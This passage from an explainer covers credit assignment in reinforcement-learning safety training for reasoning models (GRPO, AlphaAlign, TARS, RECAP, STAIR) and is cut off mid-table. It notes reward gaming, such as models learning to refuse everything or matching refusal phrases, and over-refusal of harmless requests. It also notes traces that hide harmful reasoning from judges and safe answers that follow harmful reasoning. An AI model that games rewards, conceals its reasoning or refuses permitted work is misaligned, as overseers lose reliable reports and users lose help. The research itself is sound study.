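# Turning a single end-of-answer reward into step-level and token-level signals for training safe reasoning

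## How a reasoning model learns from one score per answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. One standard way to make such a model safe is reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete response, an automatic judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The judge usually gives one score for the whole response, so the score for a 900-token response doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Working out how much each part contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

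Researchers have proposed remedies that score each reasoning step, the trace separately from the answer, the model's internal activations, or each token. Whether any of them is worth the extra effort depends on what the single score already achieves and where it fails.

### From a score to an update

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known recipe for training a reasoning model with one score per answer. DeepSeek-AI gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. One rule checked the final answer, a second checked the tags, and the reward was the sum of the two results. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This is evidence that one score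 per response can be enough when a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, but a rule usually can't check whether a response to a dangerous question is good.

An episode, or rollout, is one complete response from training, including the trace and the answer. A sparse reward is a single score given at the end of an episode. DeepSeek's episodes could be up to 32,768 tokens long in the first part of the run and up to 65,536 later, so one score was sometimes the only feedback on tens of thousands of token choices.

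*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains from first principles how a reward updates a model. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, perhaps 32,000 of them, and draws one. The logarithm of the probability of a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, multiplies each term of that sum by the response's reward and adjusts the model's parameters to increase the total. Raw rewards make the updates erratic, so practitioners subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model would have got anyway. The difference is called the advantage. The update makes a token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces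 a larger change.

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from each point in the response. That second network takes memory and training of its own. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1 and much of the safety work since, drops the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

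advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the judge finds two of four responses to a harmful prompt safe and two unsafe, the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four responses is safe, it gets +1.73 and the three unsafe ones get −0.58 each, so a safe response is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. Implementations differ slightly. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which deals with choosing training prompts, uses the sample standard deviation, which gives about ±0.87 in the first example.

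Suppose one of the safe responses is 900 tokens long, with an 850-token trace and a 50-token refusal. All 900 tokens get +1. In the formula in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the advantage has a token index, but none of the terms used to calculate it depend on that index. The sentence in which the model recognised the request as dangerous therefore gets the same +1 as a false start, a digression or a comma. GRPO still learns something about the parts of a response by combining updates from many responses. If a phrase appears equally often in safe and unsafe responses, its positive and negative updates roughly cancel, while a phrase that appears mostly in safe responses gets more positive updates than negative ones. But this takes many episodes, and each episode requires generating a full response.

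Two brakes keep the model from lurching after every batch. One clips the update, so that the algorithm gains nothing by moving a token's probability far in a single round. The other is a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the distributions are those over the next token, from the model in training and from a frozen reference copy. For distributions p and q the definition is

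KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log( p(token) ÷ q(token) )

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.51 with the reference as p and about 0.37 with the trained model as p, so the order matters. Patel explains that practitioners mostly use the trained model as p, which heavily penalises that model for favouring a token to which the reference gives almost no probability. The weight on the penalty varies widely. DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, while other groups leave the penalty out.

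### Groups with no signal

If all four scores are 0, the mean, the standard deviation and every difference from the mean are also 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to 0 in this case, and other implementations get the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The reward then produces no update. The same happens when all four scores are 1. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with 0/1 scores the standard deviation is the size of the update a prompt produces: 0.5 for two successes in four, 0.43 for one in four, and 0 for none.

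Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, measured how often this happens in safety training. They ran plain GRPO with harmful prompts and 0/1 safety scores on two families of open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3 and the smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1. In half of the groups, all eight long responses were unsafe. The judge correctly scored each of them 0, so the rewards from those groups did not change the model.

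The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a model answers a given prompt safely with probability p, a group of G responses contains both outcomes with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.5 and G = 8, 99% of groups contain both safe and unsafe answers and so give a training signal. At p = 0.01 under 8% do, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted on the prompts where the model most needs correcting. Raising the group size to 64 lifts the share to about 47% but requires generating eight times as many answers. A prompt that the model handles safely 99 times in 100 also gives almost no signal, and GRPO treats the two cases alike, although the loss hardly matters in the second.

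The same problem occurs in mathematics and programming. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found that between 28% and 45% of groups carried no signal. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all right. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks, with four responses per group, and found that 74% of groups carried no signal. In their run, 83% of responses scored zero, including partly correct programs. If every task had been equally hard, that failure rate would have left only about 47% of groups without a signal. The rest of the 74% must come from failures concentrated on particular tasks, some of which the model never solved.

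He and colleagues also found that runs with many empty groups in the first 100 steps ended with lower accuracy. Across 245 configurations, the rate of empty groups in those steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Some of that correlation must come from model size and problem difficulty, which affect both. Still, the rate is easy to monitor, and *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from failed training runs, lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

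The algorithm DAPO discards empty groups, where every advantage is zero, and samples new ones. In the comparison by He and colleagues, this required 1.8 times as much generation as plain GRPO. Their own method keeps the group and includes a few invented rewards when computing the mean and standard deviation. Every answer in an all-wrong group then gets the same negative advantage, which moves the model away from everything it tried without indicating what would be better. On mathematics, this was still enough for gains of 4 to 6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tried three other general-purpose fixes on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and none of them beat plain GRPO on average safety. Their results improved when they gave the model a ready-made safe response from outside the group to imitate. Adding this to their training setup roughly doubled the share of safe responses to harmful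 prompts, from 24% to 50%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%, until further changes to the training brought them down.

An empty group can still do harm if GRPO includes an entropy bonus, which many versions use to keep the model's outputs varied. When the advantages are all zero, only the bonus and the KL penalty affect the update. Chen and colleagues show that, among unsafe responses with equal rewards, the optimal probability of each response is then its reference probability raised to a power below 1 and rescaled. With their settings the power is one half, so if one unsafe response was nine times as likely as another, it becomes only three times as likely. In their runs the model kept giving unsafe responses to difficult prompts, and the responses became more diverse. Without an entropy bonus the power is 1, and this effect disappears.

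### Why safety is a special case

A model may work out how to carry out an attack and then refuse to help. Tests that score only the final answer count this as a success, but the reasoning can still do harm, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the trace. A clumsy derivation in mathematics matters less, because the answer is still correct.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, put 1,128 harmful queries to 19 reasoning models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o split each trace into short chunks and label what each chunk was doing, such as inferring the user's purpose, flagging a violated norm, turning towards a safe alternative or giving directly harmful content. Human annotators agreed with its labels 89% of the time. The share of trace tokens labelled as directly harmful content ranged from under 2% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 41% for the smallest R1 derivative,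 and was 23% for the full R1. These shares are averages over all queries, so they do not show how many harmful traces ended in a refusal. In a typical unsafe trace, the model guesses at the user's purpose and goes straight on to usable methods, sometimes adding a warning afterwards.

If the judge reads only the answer, an episode with harmful planning followed by a refusal gets a 1, and in a group with mixed scores GRPO gives a positive advantage to the planning as well as the refusal. If the judge reads the reasoning trace too, the episode gets a 0, and GRPO pushes down the refusal along with the planning. DeepSeek-AI trained its safety judge on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and had it give one score to the trace and final text together. This avoids rewarding a harmful trace but sometimes penalizes the sentence in which the model corrected itself.

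The other difficulty is that if the training prompts are all harmful and the reward is 1 for a safe response, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The result is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A related problem is the safety tax, the loss of general ability caused by safety training, which researchers usually measure as a drop in accuracy on mathematics and science questions. Chen and colleagues count over-refusal as part of the safety tax, but it is better to separate the two because a model can have either without the other.

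Four test sets come up again and again in this work:

- **HarmBench** measures how often a model gives a harmful response to a standard collection of harmful requests.
- **StrongREJECT** measures the same for a set of forbidden questions, which its creators designed to tell real assistance from empty compliance.
- **WildJailbreak** measures it for requests in disguise, modelled on the tricks that real users have tried on chatbots.
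- **XSTest** measures over-refusal, with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

On the first three benchmarks, a lower harmful-response rate is better. This rate is the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that obtain a harmful response, and many papers call it the attack success rate. On XSTest, a lower refusal rate is better. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.4% is one refusal, and the difference between 0.4% and 1.2% is two refusals.

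Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with DirectRefusal, a supervised method that trains the model to imitate refusals. Each cell below gives three percentages, measured before safety training, after DirectRefusal and after GRPO.

| Model | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Reasoning accuracy, mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 / 33.1 / 32.6 | 0.8 / 32.0 / 0.8 | 74.5 / 74.3 / 75.7 |
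| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 / 24.4 / 27.7 | 0.4 / 37.6 / 2.0 | 76.1 / 78.0 / 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0 / 52.3 / 31.9 | 1.2 / 43.6 / 6.4 | 69.2 / 67.6 / 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 / 32.4 / 18.8 | 0.4 / 50.0 / 25.6 | 67.7 / 62.9 / 63.3 |

Models trained with DirectRefusal refuse between a third and a half of the harmless questions, and most of them still answer many harmful ones. GRPO's results vary by model. On the two Qwen3 models, it reduces harm modestly with almost no downside. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reduces harm by nearly two thirds, but the model refuses a quarter of the harmless questions and loses more than four points of reasoning accuracy. The safety tax is therefore real but far from universal, and a result on one model family is weak evidence about another.

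The single "safety average" in many papers also needs to be read with care. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method that trains a model on its own safe responses, reports the plain mean of the three harm rates and the XSTest refusal rate, as do Chen and colleagues. After DirectRefusal, Qwen3-4B did better on all three harm tests, but its average worsened from 22.6 to 26.1 because its XSTest refusal rate rose. The average can also improve while harm rises, if over-refusal falls enough.

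### Dense and localized signals

Most proposals for finer feedback offer a "dense" signal, which means only that an episode gets many separate values, such as one per step or one per token. GRPO's +1 on each of 900 tokens is not dense, because it is one value copied 900 times. A localized signal is different in that it falls mainly on the parts of the response judged responsible for the outcome.

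The KL penalty is dense without being localized. In the form that Patel describes as common practice, the algorithm subtracts from the reward at each token

β × log( probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model )

where β sets the weight. A 900-token response gets up to 900 different values. They measure how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and drift has no particular connection with harm. If the model would have written a dangerous instruction before training and would write it now with the same probability, the penalty on those tokens is zero. A harmless change of phrasing elsewhere in the trace may get a large one.

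A signal can also target the harmful content without being dense. For example, a judge could give one score per response, and a training rule could apply that score only to the chunk with the harmful content, using labels like those of Gao and colleagues. A dense signal may therefore speed up training for reasons unrelated to finding the harmful passage, for instance because more numbers per episode steady the updates. An experiment that compares a dense signal with a sparse reward cannot separate the effect of density from the effect of location unless it also varies where the signal falls.

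Three questions help in comparing the methods:

1. **Where does the extra information come from?** A score of 0 or 1 holds at most one bit, and no formula can turn it into knowledge about the fortieth sentence of one response. Finer feedback needs another source, such as a process reward model, which scores intermediate reasoning steps, or a copy of the model that has instructions to be safe. Any such source can be wrong, and training tends to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek-AI refused to use learned judges of either outcomes or steps for its reasoning tasks for this reason, and brought in its helpfulness and safety judges only for the last 400 steps of the final stage.
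2. **What unit does it score?** The unit can be the whole trace, a reasoning step, a hidden state or a token. Smaller units allow more precise feedback, but they are harder to judge, because a single token rarely means much on its own.
3. **Does the feedback reach that unit separately, or does the method sum it into one number?** Suppose a judge grades the trace and the answer apart, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and the method adds the grades. A harmful trace before a safe refusal scores 0 + 1, and a clean trace before a harmful answer scores 1 + 0. Within the same group, GRPO gives every token of both responses the same advantage.

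## AlphaAlign: safety training with a final score and nothing finer

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used a single final score to train ordinary chat models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about safety before they answer. The method requires only that each prompt be labeled harmful or harmless, and no part of the reward depends on what the reasoning contains.

### The prompt and the reward

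AlphaAlign puts each training prompt in a template with instructions to evaluate the question's safety between one pair of tags, then answer between another. If the question is unsafe, the answer should be "Sorry, I can't comply". The template contains no safety policy or list of forbidden topics, so the model has to rely on what it learned about harm in earlier training. The template also makes correct refusals more likely from the start of training. This helps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

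Two simple checks produce the safety reward. One tests whether the tags are in place (F = 1 if they are, 0 if not). The other searches the final answer for twenty stock phrases such as "I apologize" or "I cannot" (N = 1 if it finds one, 0 if not). With weights a and b, the reward is

harmful prompt: a × F + b × N

harmless prompt: a × F − b × N

The second check detects refusals by their stock phrases, so its reward doesn't always reflect whether a reply is harmful. It would give the full reward to a reply that apologises and then provides dangerous instructions, and none to a reply that steers the user towards something safe without using a stock phrase.

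Harmless prompts also carry a helpfulness reward. A separate reward model rates each final answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean rating and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, then replaces negative values with zero. If four answers get ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their helpfulness rewards are 0, 0, 0.45 and 1.34. A refusal always gets 0. Without the floor at zero, the worst answer would get −1.34, and a refusal would score higher than that answer if b were less than 1.34. With the floor, an answer with correct tags always scores higher than a refusal with correct tags.

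Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt and update the model with PPO, so the baseline comes from a critic. The whole reward sits on the last token. The critic's prediction at position t is V(t), and the advantage is a weighted sum of later surprises:

surprise at t = reward at t + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

advantage at t = surprise at t + γλ × surprise at t+1 + (γλ)² × surprise at t+2 + …

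Here γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. When both are 1, most of the terms cancel and the advantage is the final score minus V(t). Suppose the final score is 1, and the critic's prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 when the model writes that the request is dangerous. With both settings at 1, tokens before the jump get +0.5 and tokens after it get +0.1. If λ is 0 instead, the token that caused the jump gets +0.4, the last token gets +0.1, and the rest get 0.

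AlphaAlign's tokens can therefore get different advantages, unlike those in GRPO, but the critic learns only from final scores. It can learn which sentences tend to precede a refusal, but not which sentences are harmful. If a model regularly plans an attack and then refuses, the critic learns to predict a high score throughout, so training doesn't discourage the planning.

### Results on attacks, over-refusal and general ability

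The training set had 3,000 harmful prompts, half of them rewritten to disguise their purpose, and 3,000 harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained on XSTest, so they measured over-refusal on the harmless part of another test set, CoCoNot. Large improvements took fewer than 200 training steps of 16 prompts each, or about half a pass through the data.

The table gives percentages before and after training for three instruction-tuned models. WildGuardTest is a fixed set of harmful prompts, many of them disguised. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past the target's defences. GCG appends a string of characters optimised to draw out a harmful response. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and the last column shows the change in percentage points.

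| Model | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, PAIR | Attack success, GCG | Over-refusal, CoCoNot | Accuracy change, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6 → 6.4 | 67.7 → 4.6 | 49.0 → 0.8 | 11.1 → 8.7 | +4.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 14.0 → 2.4 | 10.8 → 0.6 | 13.2 → 0.8 | 11.1 → 8.7 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1 → 0.3 | 44.4 → 0.2 | 11.0 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 6.9 | +2.9 |

The safety gains are large on every model, but the claim that AlphaAlign also reduces over-refusal and preserves general ability holds only in part. Over-refusal nearly doubled on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the Llama model lost eight points in mathematics. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points. The models got better at following everyday instructions, and an automatic judge preferred their answers to those of the untrained versions in 57% to 60% of comparisons. When Zhang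 and colleagues removed the helpfulness reward, general ability fell and safety did not improve.

There are two reasons to discount the attack results somewhat. First, the test for a successful attack starts with the same phrase matcher that supplied the training reward, and only then applies Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A model that has learned to produce the phrases could therefore score better than it should. Second, the task was easier than it is for a true reasoning model. All three models in the table had prior safety training, and the safety reasoning in the published examples is only one to three sentences long, so there is much less text to assign credit across than in a trace of several thousand tokens.

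### Three other recipes with one score

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe a recipe called TARS in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 3,600 traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1, stopping early so that its responses stayed varied. Then they ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts. For a harmful prompt, a moderation service rates the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and hate, and the reward is 1 minus the highest rating, or 1 if that rating is below 0.1. For a harmless prompt, a reward model rates how well the answer completes the task. Kim and colleagues multiply either score by a format check, so a response without the reasoning tags gets 0.

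Early TARS runs used only harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts, particularly ones that merely sound dangerous, fixed this, and the model reasoned for longer as their share increased. With the same prompts and similar compute, TARS balanced safety and compliance better than imitation of DeepSeek-R1 or reinforcement learning without reasoning. Under PAIR attacks, the TARS model blocked 94% of attempts in which it kept the reasoning format, compared with 73% for the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

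*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, a method that changes where an episode starts. Reasoning models tend to continue in the direction their reasoning starts. When Peng and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter R1 derivative continue from 200 words of reasoning by the much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter one, the larger model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72% to 35%. RECAP therefore trains the model to recover from a bad start. For half of the safety-related prompts, it inserts 500 words of bad reasoning, which is unsafe planning if the prompt is harmful and needless caution if it is harmless. The model continues from there, and a judge scores the final answer.

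The update skips the inserted words because the model did not write them. The reward is still a single final score, but every response in the group continues from the same bad opening, so any difference in score must come from the continuation.

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of which were mathematics problems. On the 8-billion-parameter R1 derivative, harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 76% before training to 27% with DAPO and 11% with RECAP. The model answered 90% of XSTest questions helpfully before training, 78% after DAPO and 92% after RECAP. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was slightly higher with RECAP than with DAPO. None of the WildJailbreak prompts came with inserted reasoning, so the benefit carried over to normal use. Human annotators rated 250 responses and found a similar advantage, judging 93% safe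 with RECAP and 82% with DAPO.

RECAP's safety judge gives a graded score taken from a guard model's raw outputs. Peng and colleagues describe this as denser feedback, but it is still one number per episode. In their tests, switching RECAP from a yes/no label to the graded score cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 18% to 11%, but also reduced helpful answers on XSTest from 95% to 92%. With DAPO, the same switch left harmful responses at 27% and reduced helpful answers from 89% to 78%. So a graded score isn't reliably better, and some of its benefit to RECAP may come from making the model more cautious.

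*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) uses the fourth recipe, which scores the trace and the answer together with a general-purpose reward model. On the 7-billion-parameter R1 derivative, the safety score on AIR-Bench, which measures refusals of requests that break regulations or company policies, rose from 0.26 to 0.66. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained the model to imitate safe traces for the same prompts, reached 0.59. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. Jia and colleagues did not report over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of the higher refusal rate is excess caution.

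AlphaAlign also says that the reward model supplies "token-level" signals, but does not explain how. Its formula has a single reward for the whole response. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, applies the usual KL penalty at every token, but that penalty does not measure harm.

| Method | Text that the judge scores | Judge for harmful prompts | Rewards per episode | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
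| AlphaAlign | Answer | Phrase matcher | One | PPO |
| TARS | Answer | Moderation service | One | GRPO |
| RECAP | Answer | Guard model | One | DAPO |
| Beyond SFT | Trace and answer together | General reward model | One, by its formula | REINFORCE++ |

### The case that a final score is enough

The most obvious argument for using only a final score is simplicity. AlphaAlign needs no annotated reasoning, and its safety reward uses only pattern matching. Building a reliable judge of steps or tokens may take more resources than sampling additional episodes.

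A final score also leaves the model free to develop its own way of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared AlphaAlign with SCoT, which trains a model to imitate written safety reasoning. In one example, a prompt presents cheating in an exam as a humorous school competition. The SCoT model checks the prompt against categories such as harassment and violence, finds no match and helps. The AlphaAlign model refuses, and its reasoning identifies cheating as unethical. On the smaller Qwen model, SCoT also refused 25% of the harmless CoCoNot prompts, compared with 9% for AlphaAlign. Peng and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced bad reasoning with safe reasoning. The model did worse than with DAPO, probably because it could earn the reward by following the inserted text.

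These comparisons favour reinforcement learning over imitation. They don't show that one score is better than many, because none of the four papers compares its final score with a step-level or token-level reward on the same data. RECAP supports the argument better, because it uses the same judges and the same number of scores as the DAPO run it is compared with and still cuts harmful responses by more than half. When a sparse reward gives disappointing results, the problem may be the training episodes rather than the reward.

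The third argument is that each additional score gives the model something else to exploit. Training against a judge of the trace favours any trace the judge accepts, including one that just leaves out the incriminating part. If nobody scores the trace, the model has no direct pressure to disguise it, and the trace may remain more useful to people who monitor the model. But a model can exploit a single score too, as the collapse in Kim and colleagues' early runs shows. They solved that problem by using a different score for a different kind of prompt, without having to score smaller units.

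### Whether the reasoning became safe

The case for a final score is much weaker if the goal includes a safe trace. Zhang and colleagues tested only the extracted final answer for safety. Their only quantitative evidence about the reasoning is a keyword measure, which adds up the probability that a given word begins at each early position in the response. After training, words such as "illegal" scored higher and "here", as in "here is how", scored lower. This suggests that the model considers harm more often, but a trace that contains the word "illegal" can still include a working plan for causing harm.

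Kim and colleagues found that, under the GCG attack, their model sometimes wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, closed the reasoning section and then gave a safe answer. Their test covers only the text after the reasoning, so these cases count as successful defences. They do not report how often this happened.

RECAP's results show how often a safe answer can follow harmful reasoning. In one attack, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with harmful reasoning and let the model write only the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model still answered safely 98% of the time, against 70% with DAPO. This protects the user-facing answer, but it also means that a safe answer from this model is weak evidence that the reasoning before it was safe. On WildJailbreak, the model stopped to reconsider in 74% of traces, against 44% with DAPO. When Peng and colleagues inserted bad reasoning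 at the start, 37% of the first reconsiderations came in the second half of what the model wrote, but they did not measure how much harmful content came before that point. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) criticises RECAP for giving the reasoning no direct supervision. It reports that trace and answer disagreed on safety in 24% of StrongREJECT responses from the same 8-billion-parameter model before any such training.

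Jia and colleagues come closest to addressing this, since their reward covers the trace. They found the whole response markedly less safe than the answer alone, but they compared the two only for the untrained model. For the trained model, they measured uncertainty about the next token after words such as "wait" and "hmm", using passages the untrained model wrote in response to unsafe prompts. The uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.09 bits. They interpret this as less unsafe exploration, but a model can be just as certain about a harmful next step.

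## STAIR: scoring reasoning steps by searching over continuations

A judge that reads only the end of a response can still provide information about the middle. Suppose a model has written two reasoning steps. Stop it there, have it finish the response 20 times, and let the judge score the 20 endings. If 12 of them are safe, the estimated chance of a safe ending from that point is 0.60. Repeating this after every step gives each partial response a value:

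value of a partial response = average score of the endings sampled from it

The judge never has to read a step. The extra information comes from extra sampling, which has to be paid for.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AlphaAlign, applied this idea to safety training in *STAIR*. They used a tree search, which devotes more of its samples to promising steps than plain sampling does, and then trained the model on comparisons between alternative steps. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which are ordinary chat models, so the reasoning is a handful of steps rather than thousands of tokens.

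### Building the tree

The model first has to write in separable steps. GPT-4o rewrote responses to about 20,000 prompts as titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. Half the prompts were about safety and half about general helpfulness. Fine-tuning on the rewritten responses taught the model the format, including markers that the search uses to locate the start and end of each step.

The search then builds one tree per prompt, with the prompt at the root and one reasoning step at each node below it. It makes 200 passes, and each pass has four parts:

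1. **Selection.** The algorithm walks down from the root, choosing at each level the child with the highest value of v + 1.5 × √(ln N ÷ n). Here v is the child's average reward so far, n is how often the search has visited it, and N is how often the search has visited its parent.
2. **Expansion.** If an earlier pass already visited the node at the bottom of this walk, the model writes four alternative next steps and the algorithm picks one at random.
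3. **Rollout.** The model finishes the response from there and rates its own final answer.
4. **Backpropagation.** The reward goes into the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

The selection formula balances high-value steps against rarely visited ones. Suppose a parent has had 24 visits. A child with a value of 1.5 after 20 visits scores 2.10, while a sibling with a value of 0.5 after two visits scores 2.39, so the search tries the sibling next. For backpropagation, suppose a node's first three endings received rewards of 2, 1.5 and −2, giving the node a value of 0.5. A fourth ending with a reward of −3 lowers the value to about −0.38.

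The search returns more often to branches that do well, so these averages are higher than those from plain sampling and closer to a step's best outcome than to its typical one.

### Combining safety and helpfulness

The model rates each final answer twice. Safety S is +1 or −1, and helpfulness H is a mark from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. The reward is

R = S × H + 2 × S

This equals S × (H + 2), and H + 2 is never below 1, so the reward is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. Even a useless safe answer therefore scores higher than any unsafe one. Greater helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer, from 1 up to 3, and lowers it for an unsafe answer, from −1 down to −3, because detailed help with a harmful request is worse than vague help.

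Zhang and colleagues derived a family of formulas with similar properties and tested four in a small run. StrongREJECT scores ranged only from 0.663 to 0.675, so the exact formula seems to matter little.

The model in training produces the ratings, with some help from a rule that looks for the word "sorry" and checks the length of the answer. For the safety rating, the model is prompted to count anything other than a direct refusal of a harmful request as unsafe. The prompt contains the question and the final answer but none of the reasoning.

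### Turning sibling steps into training data

After the search, each node has several children that continue the same text in different ways, and those with higher values tend to lead to better endings. Zhang and colleagues pair two siblings if their values differ by more than one threshold and the higher value exceeds a second threshold, which excludes pairs in which both steps are bad.

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. For each step, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that built the tree. The loss for a pair is

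−log σ( β × log r(preferred) − β × log r(rejected) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the two ratios. The loss has no term for the earlier steps that the siblings share. The signal is therefore localized to the step where the two responses diverge, although it treats all the tokens within that step alike.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of search and training. Each round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 helpfulness prompts, and the last two also included disguised attacks. They used the improved model from each round to build the search trees for the next.

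### Results and the cost of the search

Each cell below gives the result before training, after format fine-tuning, and after all three rounds. Higher is always better. The StrongREJECT column is a "goodness" score from 0 to 1, averaged over two attacks that disguise the request. The XSTest column covers only harmful prompts, so it measures correct refusals and not over-refusal. WildChat contains highly toxic prompts from real users, and AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's.

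| Model | StrongREJECT goodness | XSTest, harmful prompts refused (%) | WildChat, refused (%) | AlpacaEval wins (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 / 0.65 / 0.88 | 88.0 / 85.5 / 99.0 | 47.9 / 50.7 / 69.9 | 25.6 / 31.2 / 38.7 | 85.6 / 86.1 / 87.6 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.38 / 0.74 / 0.85 | 72.5 / 83.5 / 99.0 | 47.5 / 62.6 / 80.6 | 20.1 / 20.3 / 26.3 | 87.5 / 84.6 / 85.8 |

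The models became much safer without becoming less useful on AlpacaEval, though Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost two points. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused XSTest's harmless questions, so it is unclear whether over-refusal increased. The tree search produced only part of the safety gain. Imitating GPT-4o's structured reasoning produced about half of Llama's gain on StrongREJECT and three quarters of Qwen's.

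To isolate the effect of step-level training, Zhang and colleagues selected equal numbers of step pairs and whole-response pairs from the first round's trees for Llama, and trained a model on each set with DPO. Goodness rose from 0.654 to 0.696 with step pairs and to 0.666 with whole responses. Step pairs also did slightly better on the other three tests. This is good evidence for finer feedback, since the data source and algorithm were the same, but it comes from one round on one model. Fresh data made a larger difference, with goodness reaching 0.880 when the model rebuilt its trees between rounds, against 0.734 when it trained on the prompts from all three rounds at once.

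The whole process took 30 hours on eight Nvidia A800 GPUs, most of it spent generating the trees. Each tree takes 15 seconds on average. Its 200 passes produce about 200 completed responses per prompt, 25 times as many as in a GRPO run with groups of eight. But one tree yields many comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues put the time per usable pair at 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for a method that samples and rates whole responses.

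Zhang and colleagues also trained a process reward model on 70,000 pairs from the trees, so that it could score a partial response without further sampling. Using this model to choose among several candidates raised Llama's goodness score by another 0.06. Choosing the best of eight responses took 1.07 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.31 for a single response.

### Blame as a change in value

STAIR compares different steps at the same point. Step values can also divide the blame among the steps of a single response. Suppose a response to a harmful prompt has three steps and ends unsafely, and sampling gives these chances of a safe ending:

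| Point in the response | Chance of a safe ending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.60 | |
| After the first step | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| After the second step | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| After the third step | 0 | −0.10 |

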